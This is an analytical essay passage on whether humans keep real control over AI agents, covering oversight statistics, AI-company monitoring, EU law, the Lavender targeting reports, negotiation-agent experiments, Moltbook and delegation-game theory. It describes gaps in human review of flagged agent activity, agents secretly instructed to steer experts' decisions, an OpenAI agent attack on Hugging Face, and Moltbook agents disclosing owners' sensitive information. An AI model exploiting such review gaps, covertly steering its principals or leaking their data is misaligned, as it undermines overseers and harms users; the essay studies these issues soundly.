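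### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how habits change as people use Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent went from 5% to around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

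Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the figures describe standby control, and they are among the few from everyday use to suggest that people keep that control as they delegate more.

Only some interruptions correct the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%). Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction, so this figure has the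 same weakness as an override rate.

Some of the change may also come from who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after ten. Kasneci and Kasneci call the worrying alternative "calibration debt". People see an agent do well many times and start to rely on it more than its record justifies, and severe failures are too rare to correct them. Repeating the planted-command test with beginners and experienced users working on their own projects would help settle which account is right.

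Some direct evidence supports the view that people intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. As Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, a better agent also gives people less reason to stay informed, so the same people may be intervening less for both reasons.

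On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one of them is making a decision, but from options the agent chose.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, studied experts who made research decisions with help from AI agents. The agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the experts chose that option 86% of the time. The agents' effect depends on how often the experts would have chosen the same options anyway. If that was much less than 86% of the time, whoever instructed the agents had largely settled the experts' decisions.

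### Human review inside AI companies

The companies that build these agents also use them to develop the next ones. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, call the gradual delegation of this research to AI agents "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

By one estimate, humans review less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity for safety. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly one or two in every thousand records of agent activity, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. This implies that the company's most-used internal platform produces between 50 and 100 million records a week, of which humans read at most one in a million.

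This tiny share is less alarming than it sounds because it counts only special safety reviews. Engineers may also look at an agent's code or results during ordinary work.

As with the alarm for North Line's board, human review depends on the right records reaching a person, and the companies have published little evidence that they do. For every record that a human reads, about 2,000 flagged ones go unread. Apollo has planted failures in agents' records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

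Reviewers can also make the right decision too late. In one OpenAI case from September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. OpenAI describes another case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an attack on 11–13 July against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Until then, its managers could not use whatever authority they had over those agents to respond, because they did not know the agents were involved.

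For decisions, the most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026). It reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Anthropic also reports that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

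The figure therefore shows how much work has moved into a form where human control depends on supervision and approval, but not how much those approvals change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers in its summary that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. The body of the paper is more cautious. It calls decision-making the least advanced part of handoff, and finds that people still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions about whether to train or release a model.

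Pistillo and colleagues propose checking whether humans actually make those decisions by planting flawed proposals among the ones senior staff must authorise and reporting how many the staff override. The Claude Code study ran this test on paid testers. The people who sign off a new model have more time and more at stake, so they would probably do better than the testers' 13.6%, but no published result shows by how much.

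### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid this rule by having a clerk press a button to approve each decision. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

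The EU Court of Justice closed a related loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the bank chose whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

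Like the counterfactual test, the judgment is based on what determines the result, not on who formally makes the decision. But the court considered how much the machine's output matters, while the counterfactual test measures how much the human's wishes do, and the two can differ. A bank that has thought hard about its lending policy and chosen a score that fits it draws strongly on the score and still gets the outcomes it wants. The court would not distinguish it from a bank that has used the same score for years without understanding it.

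Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

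People who have these abilities may not use them. The Polish clerks could override the score, and the testers could refuse the command. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that poor designs create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A company could document a stop button and a training course for Article 14 and still have reviewers who catch one error in seven.

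The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many will fall outside these duties because the high-risk class covers only safety components of regulated products and eight listed areas of use, such as education and justice. An agent that sets freight prices would probably not be included. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

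Both laws mainly protect the people a system affects, such as a borrower whom an algorithm rejects or a patient whose scan it misreads. They do little for a principal that is losing control of its own agent. If North Line's directors sign 400 port contracts without understanding them, that probably breaches neither Article 22 nor Article 14.

### Approving targets

The best-known report of token approval concerns a military system, a category the AI Act excludes. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system marked people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.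 One officer said he added nothing as a human and served only as a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described its systems as tools that help analysts combine information. It said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may reduce a required examination to seconds. Outsiders have no records to check the twenty-second figure against, and nobody has published how often officers refused a target.

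The investigation also reports that the army authorised wide use of the system after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found it right about 90% of the time. This is a grim case of the "good proposals" defence, because at that accuracy an officer who approves every target is right about nine times out of ten. Checking a target's sex would catch only the mistakes where the person was a woman.

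If the account is accurate, the officers who approved individual targets had little effective control over who died, while the commanders who accepted an error rate of one in ten had a great deal. The commanders could have required a longer examination of each target and struck fewer of them. As in Poland, control had shifted from the people who signed each case to those who set the terms. Counting signatures would not show how little control the officers had or that their commanders were responsible.

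Since the 2010s, states have discussed whether international law should require more than formal human approval of attacks by autonomous weapons. They have done so mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on these weapons in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Exercising judgement requires more of an officer than approving does, but the phrase doesn't specify how long the officer must look at a target or what he must be able to find out about it. No treaty in force sets a minimum for either.

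## Do AI agents carry their principals' differences into the outcome?

Researchers can test a principal's influence by changing who gives the instructions and seeing whether the result changes. If North Line's agent would negotiate the same port contract whichever board had briefed it, its board has little influence. This could easily happen, because many agents run on the same few models, and a model might bargain the same way for everybody.

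### One used car and hundreds of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for two AI agents, one to haggle as the buyer of a used Toyota and one as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them left $4,000 to divide. Without a deal, neither gained anything. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. Each participant's bonus was the average of her two agents' gains divided by 1,000, so she earned $2 if each agent got half of the $4,000.

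Everyone therefore had the same aim and the same facts. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers, adds that 299 people wrote instructions for the agents, which all ran on the same model. The buying agents negotiated with the selling agents in a round-robin tournament. For comparison, another 304 people negotiated directly with each other.

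A tournament like this separates the effect of an author from the luck of whom her agent meets. Suppose Ana's selling agent gets $21,000 from one buyer's agent and $20,000 from another, while Ben's gets $19,500 and $18,500 from the same two. Ana's agent does $1,500 better both times, which suggests that her instructions are better. If Ana's agent got $21,000 and $18,500 while Ben's got $18,500 and $21,000, neither would have a consistent advantage. A simple model of the price is

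price = overall average + effect of the seller's author + effect of the buyer's author + remainder.

The remainder covers the model's randomness and anything specific to the pair. Prices would vary a little even if all the authors had written the same prompt, because a model can respond to it differently each time. If the authors made no difference, the remainder would account for nearly all the variation.

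According to eLLMo, about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus was associated with who wrote their instructions. eLLMo sells carefully written buyer personas, so it has a commercial interest in this figure. But its figure for the effect of participants' measured traits, about 17%, matches the 16.9% in a presentation by Imas, which is some reason to trust the rest. The 73% combines the effects of two writers in each deal, one for the buyer and one for the seller. If they contributed equally, each would account for about 36%, and a principal's result would depend as much on the other side's instructions as on her own.

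Imas's presentation also reports that prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning, explained 63% of the variation. The agents had no information about their prompt writers' age, sex or personality, so those traits could affect the price only through the prompts.

Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves, and eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents. About 35% of the deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% of those between agents. Some differences between people also reversed. Women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but selling agents that women instructed did better than those that men instructed. So the agents did carry human differences into the outcome, though a person who bargains badly might instruct an agent well.

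Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean skill at instructing an AI agent to pursue one's own objective effectively. People differed in this skill, and their individual characteristics partly predicted how much of it they had. It could become a new source of inequality, because two people who want the same thing and use the same model can get very different deals.

This is good evidence that the person behind an agent can affect the outcome, but it does not show that the person's wishes do. All the participants wanted the same thing, so differences in their wishes cannot explain why their results differed. If everyone had been equally good at instructing an agent, the 73% would have been much lower, although nobody would have had less control. To test effective control, an experimenter would have to vary the aim. She could ask some participants to get the highest price and others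 to sell as quickly as possible, and then check whether each group's outcomes shifted toward its aim.

### A market among colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents served people who wanted different things. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in a marketplace where Claude agents did all the buying and selling. Before trading, Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what she wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how her agent should negotiate. Once trading began, the employees could not intervene, and the agents did not ask for their approval.

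Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real, and participants learned which one after answering a survey. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

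The choice of model affected prices. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price across the four versions. These estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented her and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

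Participants apparently did not notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

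The rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness ratings. With so few people, a 17 to 11 split could occur if nobody could tell the difference or if nearly three quarters of people could. A few dollars on a second-hand book may also not be worth noticing, and more deals are not always better. But the survey showed participants their results from all four versions, a comparison customers normally can't make. Someone who saw only that her bike had sold for $38 could not know that it sold for $65 in another version.

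This kind of ignorance would weaken standby control, because a seller who thinks $38 is fair has no reason to change her instructions or switch agents. North Line's board could compare its freight rates with its rivals' rates, but it might have nothing to compare a confidential port contract with.

Each person's model was also assigned by chance, so the price differences between Opus and Haiku are not evidence of what people wanted. Anthropic separately examined the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found a remaining advantage of about $1, which was not statistically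 significant. Aggressive instructions also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid.

### Why the two markets gave different answers

Imas and colleagues found that instructions made a large difference to the price of the car, while Anthropic's Project Deal found no clear effect, a tension Anthropic acknowledges. But the two experiments varied different things. Imas and colleagues compared whole playbooks, which could include rules for when to make a concession and when to walk away. Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, whether each person had asked for aggression, which Claude judged from the interviews.

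The asking price is also an instruction, arguably a more important one than the tone. If aggressive sellers got more because they asked for more, their wishes did affect the result. But people also ask more for better things, so the $6 might only mean that the aggressive sellers owned nicer goods. Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by giving the same item a different asking price in each version of the market.

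Project Deal was also much better at detecting the effect of the model than the effect of aggression. Anthropic assigned models at random and could compare the same person or item under both models. Participants chose for themselves whether to be aggressive, so Anthropic had to compare different people. It estimates that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3 less to $4.50 more. The experiment might therefore have missed a saving from aggression as large as the one from Opus.

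People's incentives also differed. The participants in *Agentic Interactions* earned more if their agents took more of the surplus, and they could rehearse. Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues. The employee who wanted to seem nice may have been happy to sell for less, in which case his agent served him well by not pressing for a higher price.

An agent's manner can also change without affecting the result. A participant called Rowan told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent did so in great detail, telling a seller that it had walked until its boots had holes in them and wiping away a tear. But Rowan was the buyer of the folding bike, and its price depended heavily on which AI model the seller had. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) similarly found that rewriting the request did not change the outcome in games where one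 agent asks another for money.

Instructions about how to plan may matter more than instructions to be tough or friendly, which leave the planning to the model. MIT Sloan describes a competition for negotiating agents in which the winner worked through its goals, trade-offs and possible concessions before making offers. A principal can use a playbook to require the same preparation.

The level of detail in the instructions may also explain why the experiments differ on how much the model matters. According to Imas's presentation, better models made little difference to the car negotiations, whereas in Project Deal they made a clear one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. An agent that starts from a short interview and faces more than 500 listings has to work out much more for itself than one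 with a detailed playbook for a single car, so its developer's choices matter more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to give strong and weak models both short and detailed instructions for the same goods.

### Do agents take after their owners?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. They periodically read the site and post or comment without asking their owners. Many owners also use the same agent for everyday tasks, so it may already have seen their files and messages.

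Many agents have a public link to their owner's Twitter/X account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these links to match 10,659 agents with their owners. It compared each pair's writing on 43 features, including how often they discussed cryptocurrency, how angry they sounded and how long their sentences were. For 37 of the features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher.

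Agents did resemble their owners, but only weakly. The median rank correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means owners and agents come in exactly the same order. The strongest correlation, 0.174, was for the use of capital letters. On a broader measure of how similar two people's texts are, matched pairs of owner and agent scored 0.288 and random pairs 0.205.

These correlations are weak partly because the data are limited. Luo and colleagues collected at most ten tweets per owner, and half of the agents had posted no more than twice. They also cite earlier research that found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.15 between one person's style on two different platforms. By that standard, a correlation of 0.07 between an agent and its owner is quite a noticeable resemblance. But the median correlation was lowest for moral and political values (0.043) and highest for topics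 (0.101), while a principal who cares about the outcome would probably want their agent to resemble them more in values than in topics.

It is also unclear how the resemblance arises. Luo and colleagues found it even among agents without a public description, and take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. But owners can also write private configuration files, which could explain the resemblance too. Luo and colleagues state in their introduction that the tweets came before the agents, which would rule out agents influencing owners. Yet according to their data description, they collected each owner's latest tweets as of 7 February, several days after the last agent posts, so some owners may have been tweeting about what their agents had just done.

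A simpler explanation is that some owners were writing the posts themselves. A security flaw let people post as any agent. Security researchers at Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish human from machine activity by its timing. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in will make those intervals less regular. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean.

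Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough (a coefficient below 0.5) to look autonomous, while 54.8% posted irregularly enough (above 1) to suggest human influence. Li then traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that had irregular timing, the platform's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

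Timing is an imperfect guide, because an agent can post irregularly when its computer is off or when little on the site prompts it to post. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown. This suggests their owners were paying attention, but an attentive owner might still leave the writing to the agent.

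Luo and colleagues tested whether human posting could explain their result. When they removed 2,142 agents with a coefficient above 1, 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant. But at least half of their agents had two posts or fewer, and so at most one gap between posts. Variation in timing can't be measured from one gap, so the test could not have detected owners who wrote these agents' posts themselves.

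If Li is right, the humans on Moltbook had more influence than the headlines suggested. But much of that influence came from stepping in at particular moments, so we can learn little from it about what an agent does when its owner leaves it alone.

### What happens to an agent's stated persona?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month and compared the agents' writing with their public self-descriptions. As a baseline, they paired descriptions with other agents' writing at random and set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs passed. Of the real posts, 5.83% passed, so by this measure posts matched their own agent's description hardly more often than another agent's. Comments matched somewhat more often, at 11.03%.

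Agents' posts also matched their descriptions less over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the description fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The later figure is a running average that includes the earlier days, so similarity on the seventh day alone was probably lower. Similarity also fell after an agent's most popular post. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward of upvotes, but the general decline over time could explain some of it.

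An agent's description is a poor record of what its owner wants, so an agent that departs from its description is not necessarily escaping its owner's control. More than half of the posts in the dataset were standardised messages for creating and trading a digital token, and on 9 February they made up 96% of the day's posts. An agent described as a lover of philosophy that spends the day minting tokens is not following its description, but it may be doing exactly what its owner set it up to do.

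An experiment on the same site found that configuration can have a large effect. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and changed one part of the set-up at a time. Among four agents with the same model and rules but different personality files, one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one told to explain things averaged 261. Agents with the default personality but different models ranged from about 92 to 216 words.

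At the start of every session, about 400 times in the week, Wilson and colleagues told their agents to behave according to a personality file that the agents could not edit. This may be why these agents kept to their instructions better than the agents in *MoltNet* did. The personalities were also deliberately extreme, and because each had only one agent, some of the differences may be due to chance. Like Luo and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues mostly measured style, such as word count, which does not show whether an agent got its owner anything she wanted.

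### Resembling a principal and serving her

An agent can resemble its principal without serving the principal's aims. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard of the exact model he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly from a short interview, but he had no use for a second snowboard.

Resemblance can even do harm. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the Moltbook agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as health or financial details. An increase of one standard deviation in an agent's resemblance to its owner went with a rise of 1.32 percentage points in the chance of a disclosure. Familiarity with the owner may explain both the resemblance and the disclosures, since an agent that has read someone's messages can copy her style and repeat her secrets. If North Line's AI learned to write like the company's chair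 by reading his correspondence, it might also reveal to a port how badly the company needs a slot.

Conversely, an agent can serve its principal without resembling her. A shy person may want an agent that bargains boldly. A test of how well an agent serves its principal must therefore compare what it does with what she would want, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) comes closer to this than the Moltbook studies do. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries, then described their preferences in a prompt for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Overall, an AI given a participant's past choices did better than one given her prompt, though results varied considerably from person to person. The choices apparently contained information that participants had left out of their prompts.

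The gap nearly closed as people's prompts became more like AI-written prompts. So prompts can become more alike in wording while serving their authors better. If a vendor helped all its customers write clear instructions, their agents might start to sound the same, and an observer who looked only for variety would wrongly conclude that the customers had lost influence.

The timing of a principal's influence also matters. In both markets, people could influence their agents only before trading began. The car negotiators could at least rehearse, see what their instructions led to and revise them. Project Deal's participants could not rehearse or revise, and Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents this way. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that studies of autonomous negotiation tend to leave out how much control users have, although this varies among real products. Owners on Moltbook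 could intervene at any time, and Wilson and colleagues' experiment with personality files suggests that an owner can change her agent's behaviour from the next session on by rewriting its file.

A principal who can instruct her agent only at the start has no way to tell it if her wishes change. Suppose North Line's board tells its agent in January to seek slots early in the week, and in March its largest fruit importer moves to weekend deliveries. The January instructions may have shaped every contract so far and still be wrong for the next one. Neither market experiment tested for continuing influence, which would require changing some principals' aims halfway through the bargaining, letting them tell their agents, and seeing whether the later deals differed.

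## If every AI obeys its own principal, do the principals get what they want?

North Line's AI may follow its board's wishes perfectly, but the port timetable also depends on South Line's AI. Obedient AIs can leave their principals with far less than they could have had. One principal may even have no influence on the outcome.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study this situation mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, each principal hands all her moves to one agent, and the agents play against one another. A player's strategy is her plan for what to do, and her payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for her. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could raise her payoff by changing only her own strategy.

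### Two cars and two passengers

A delegation game consists of two games with the same moves. The agents' game specifies the agents' payoffs, which determine how they play. The principals' game specifies how much the principals value the same outcomes.

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' payoffs reflect speed and comfort, so both do worse if they take the same road and cause congestion. The passengers have their own preferences, separate from these payoffs.

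| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is also there, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. The only equilibrium therefore puts both cars on the autobahn, and the passengers get 2 and 3. Yet both passengers would most like the first car to take the beachfront road and the second to take the autobahn, which would give them 4 and 6.

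The first car does not share its passenger's preference for the scenic route. If it did, it would take the beachfront road, and both passengers would get their favourite outcome even if the second car stayed the same. Sourbut and colleagues call this a control problem. They call it a cooperation problem when agents work badly together, even if each acts in line with its principal's wishes.

Better cooperation between the cars would not reliably help these passengers. When the cars take different roads, their payoffs add up to 8 whichever car gets the autobahn, but the passengers' payoffs add up to either 6 or 10, depending on which car gets it.

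### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both problems into alignment (whether the players want the same things) and capability (how good they are at getting what they want). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. To compare preferences, they first shift and rescale everyone's payoffs, because multiplying all of a person's payoffs by ten does not change what she prefers.

- Individual alignment measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. The formula is IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖, where ûᵢ and uᵢ are the rescaled payoffs of principal i and agent i, and the bars stand for the size of the gap between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
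- Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to what the others do. The formula is ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ, where εᵢ is the share it misses of the difference between its worst and best possible replies.
- Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. The formula is CA = 1 − Σ sᵢ‖μ − uᵢ‖, where μ is the weighted average of the agents' rescaled payoffs and sᵢ is the weight of agent i, which is larger if its original payoffs varied more.
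- Collective capability, CC, measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve. If CC is δ, their average payoff is at least w_ε + δ(w★ − w₀). Here w★ is the best average they could reach, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average if each agent may also make mistakes of size εᵢ.

A car's individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest gap between its payoff and its passenger's for the same outcome, with payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1. For the four outcomes, in the order of the table, the first car's payoffs are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, for the outcome the passenger likes best, so the car's alignment is 1/3. The second car's is 5/6, and the cars' collective alignment is 1/3. When both cars take the autobahn, each has an individual capability of 1 because it has made its best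 reply, but their collective capability is 0.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. Perfect individual alignment therefore puts no limit on how badly the agents cooperate.

### How much can the principals lose?

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best average available to them:

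ŵ★ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R.

On the left, ŵ★ is the principals' best attainable average and ŵ is what they get. The first term on the right is the possible loss from misalignment. It is larger for principals with stronger preferences (m̂ᵢ), and it is zero if every agent has its principal's preferences. n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the gaps.

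The part in square brackets is the agents' own loss, and r converts it into the principals' units. Its first term, w₀ − w_ε, is the loss from individual mistakes. Small mistakes can cause a large loss when several agents make them. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both choose A. If one chooses B, the other gets 1 by choosing A, 0.99 by choosing B and nothing by choosing C. An agent that responds to B with B therefore gets 99% of the most it could get. But if both choose B, they get 0.99 each instead of 100.

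The second piece, (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀), comes from failing to cooperate. The last piece, R, covers the loss that can arise when the agents, taken together, give the principals' interests different weights from those in the principals' average. R can be set to zero if the weights match or if all the agents have the same preferences.

The theorem's ceiling on the loss can be too high to be useful. For the two cars, using the same measure of gaps as before, the ceiling is about 3.67. The passengers' average falls by 2.5, from 5 to 2.5, and even the worst outcome would lower it by only 3.5.

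In their main simulation, Sourbut and colleagues held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and at each step generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the ceiling became looser in larger games.

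This pattern follows partly from the definitions. Collective capability is defined by how well the agents do together, so a higher value goes with better results for principals whose agents are well aligned. The simulations also left out randomised strategies, because no practical method finds all the approximate equilibria when players can randomise.

Random games also represent rivalry poorly because they are rarely prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. With two players, two moves each and independent random payoffs, the chance of one is only 1 in 144. Price wars and arms races are often prisoner's dilemmas, so cooperation may matter more between real rivals than it did in the simulations.

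These quantities would be hard to measure outside a simulation. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment is far easier than capability to estimate from limited observations. To judge capability, an observer needs to know what the agents could have achieved instead and to see them act both alone and together.

### Perfect obedience with almost everything lost

Suppose the two governments with a shared sea border have no treaty yet, and each has an AI that decides whether to send out naval patrols or hold them back. If both hold back, each government gets 100. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 101. If both patrol, each gets 1.

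Each AI has exactly its government's preferences and never makes a mistake, so individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Patrolling is always the better move, since it brings 101 instead of 100 if the other side doesn't patrol and 1 instead of 0 if it does. In the only equilibrium, both sides patrol and each government gets 1, although each would have gotten 100 if neither had patrolled.

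To express the loss as a share, Sourbut and colleagues divide it by the distance between an ideal average, in which every principal gets her own favourite outcome at once, and the average if each got her worst. The ideal here is 101, which the governments cannot both have, and the worst is 0. The normalised loss is

(100 − 1) / (101 − 0) = 99/101,

or about 98%. A result in their paper, Lemma 2, is that suitable payoffs can bring this share as close to 100% as one likes. If mutual restraint were worth 10,000 and patrolling alone 10,001, it would be 99.98%.

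Under the theorem, the whole loss comes from failed cooperation. The terms for misalignment, mistakes and unequal weights are all zero, and the cooperation term, (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀), is 1 × (100 − 1) = 99. In this case, the theorem's ceiling on the loss equals the actual loss.

This can happen even when the agents have similar interests. Suppose two travellers have lost identical suitcases and each has an AI that claims between $2 and $100 from the airline, in whole dollars. The airline pays both travellers the lower of the two claims, then adds $2 for whoever claimed less and takes $2 from whoever claimed more. If both claim $100, both get $100. But either AI could get $101 by claiming $99, the other would then do better with $98, and so on until both claim $2, which is the only equilibrium. The travellers' payments never differ by more than $4, so they largely agree about which outcomes are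 good. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the share lost approaches 100%.

### Whose interests count for more?

Suppose all the agents have their principals' preferences, make no mistakes and cooperate fully. Proposition 3 in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* shows that the outcome is then efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off. But there are usually many efficient outcomes, and how well each principal does can differ greatly between them.

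Agents that cooperate fully maximise the sum of their payoffs, so the result depends on the scale of each agent's payoffs. Suppose North Line and South Line each rate three port timetables from 0 to 10, and their AIs choose the timetable with the highest total.

| Timetable | Value to North Line | Value to South Line | Total with equal weights | Total if North Line counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
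| North Line's favourite | 10 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 14 | 35 |
| South Line's favourite | 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

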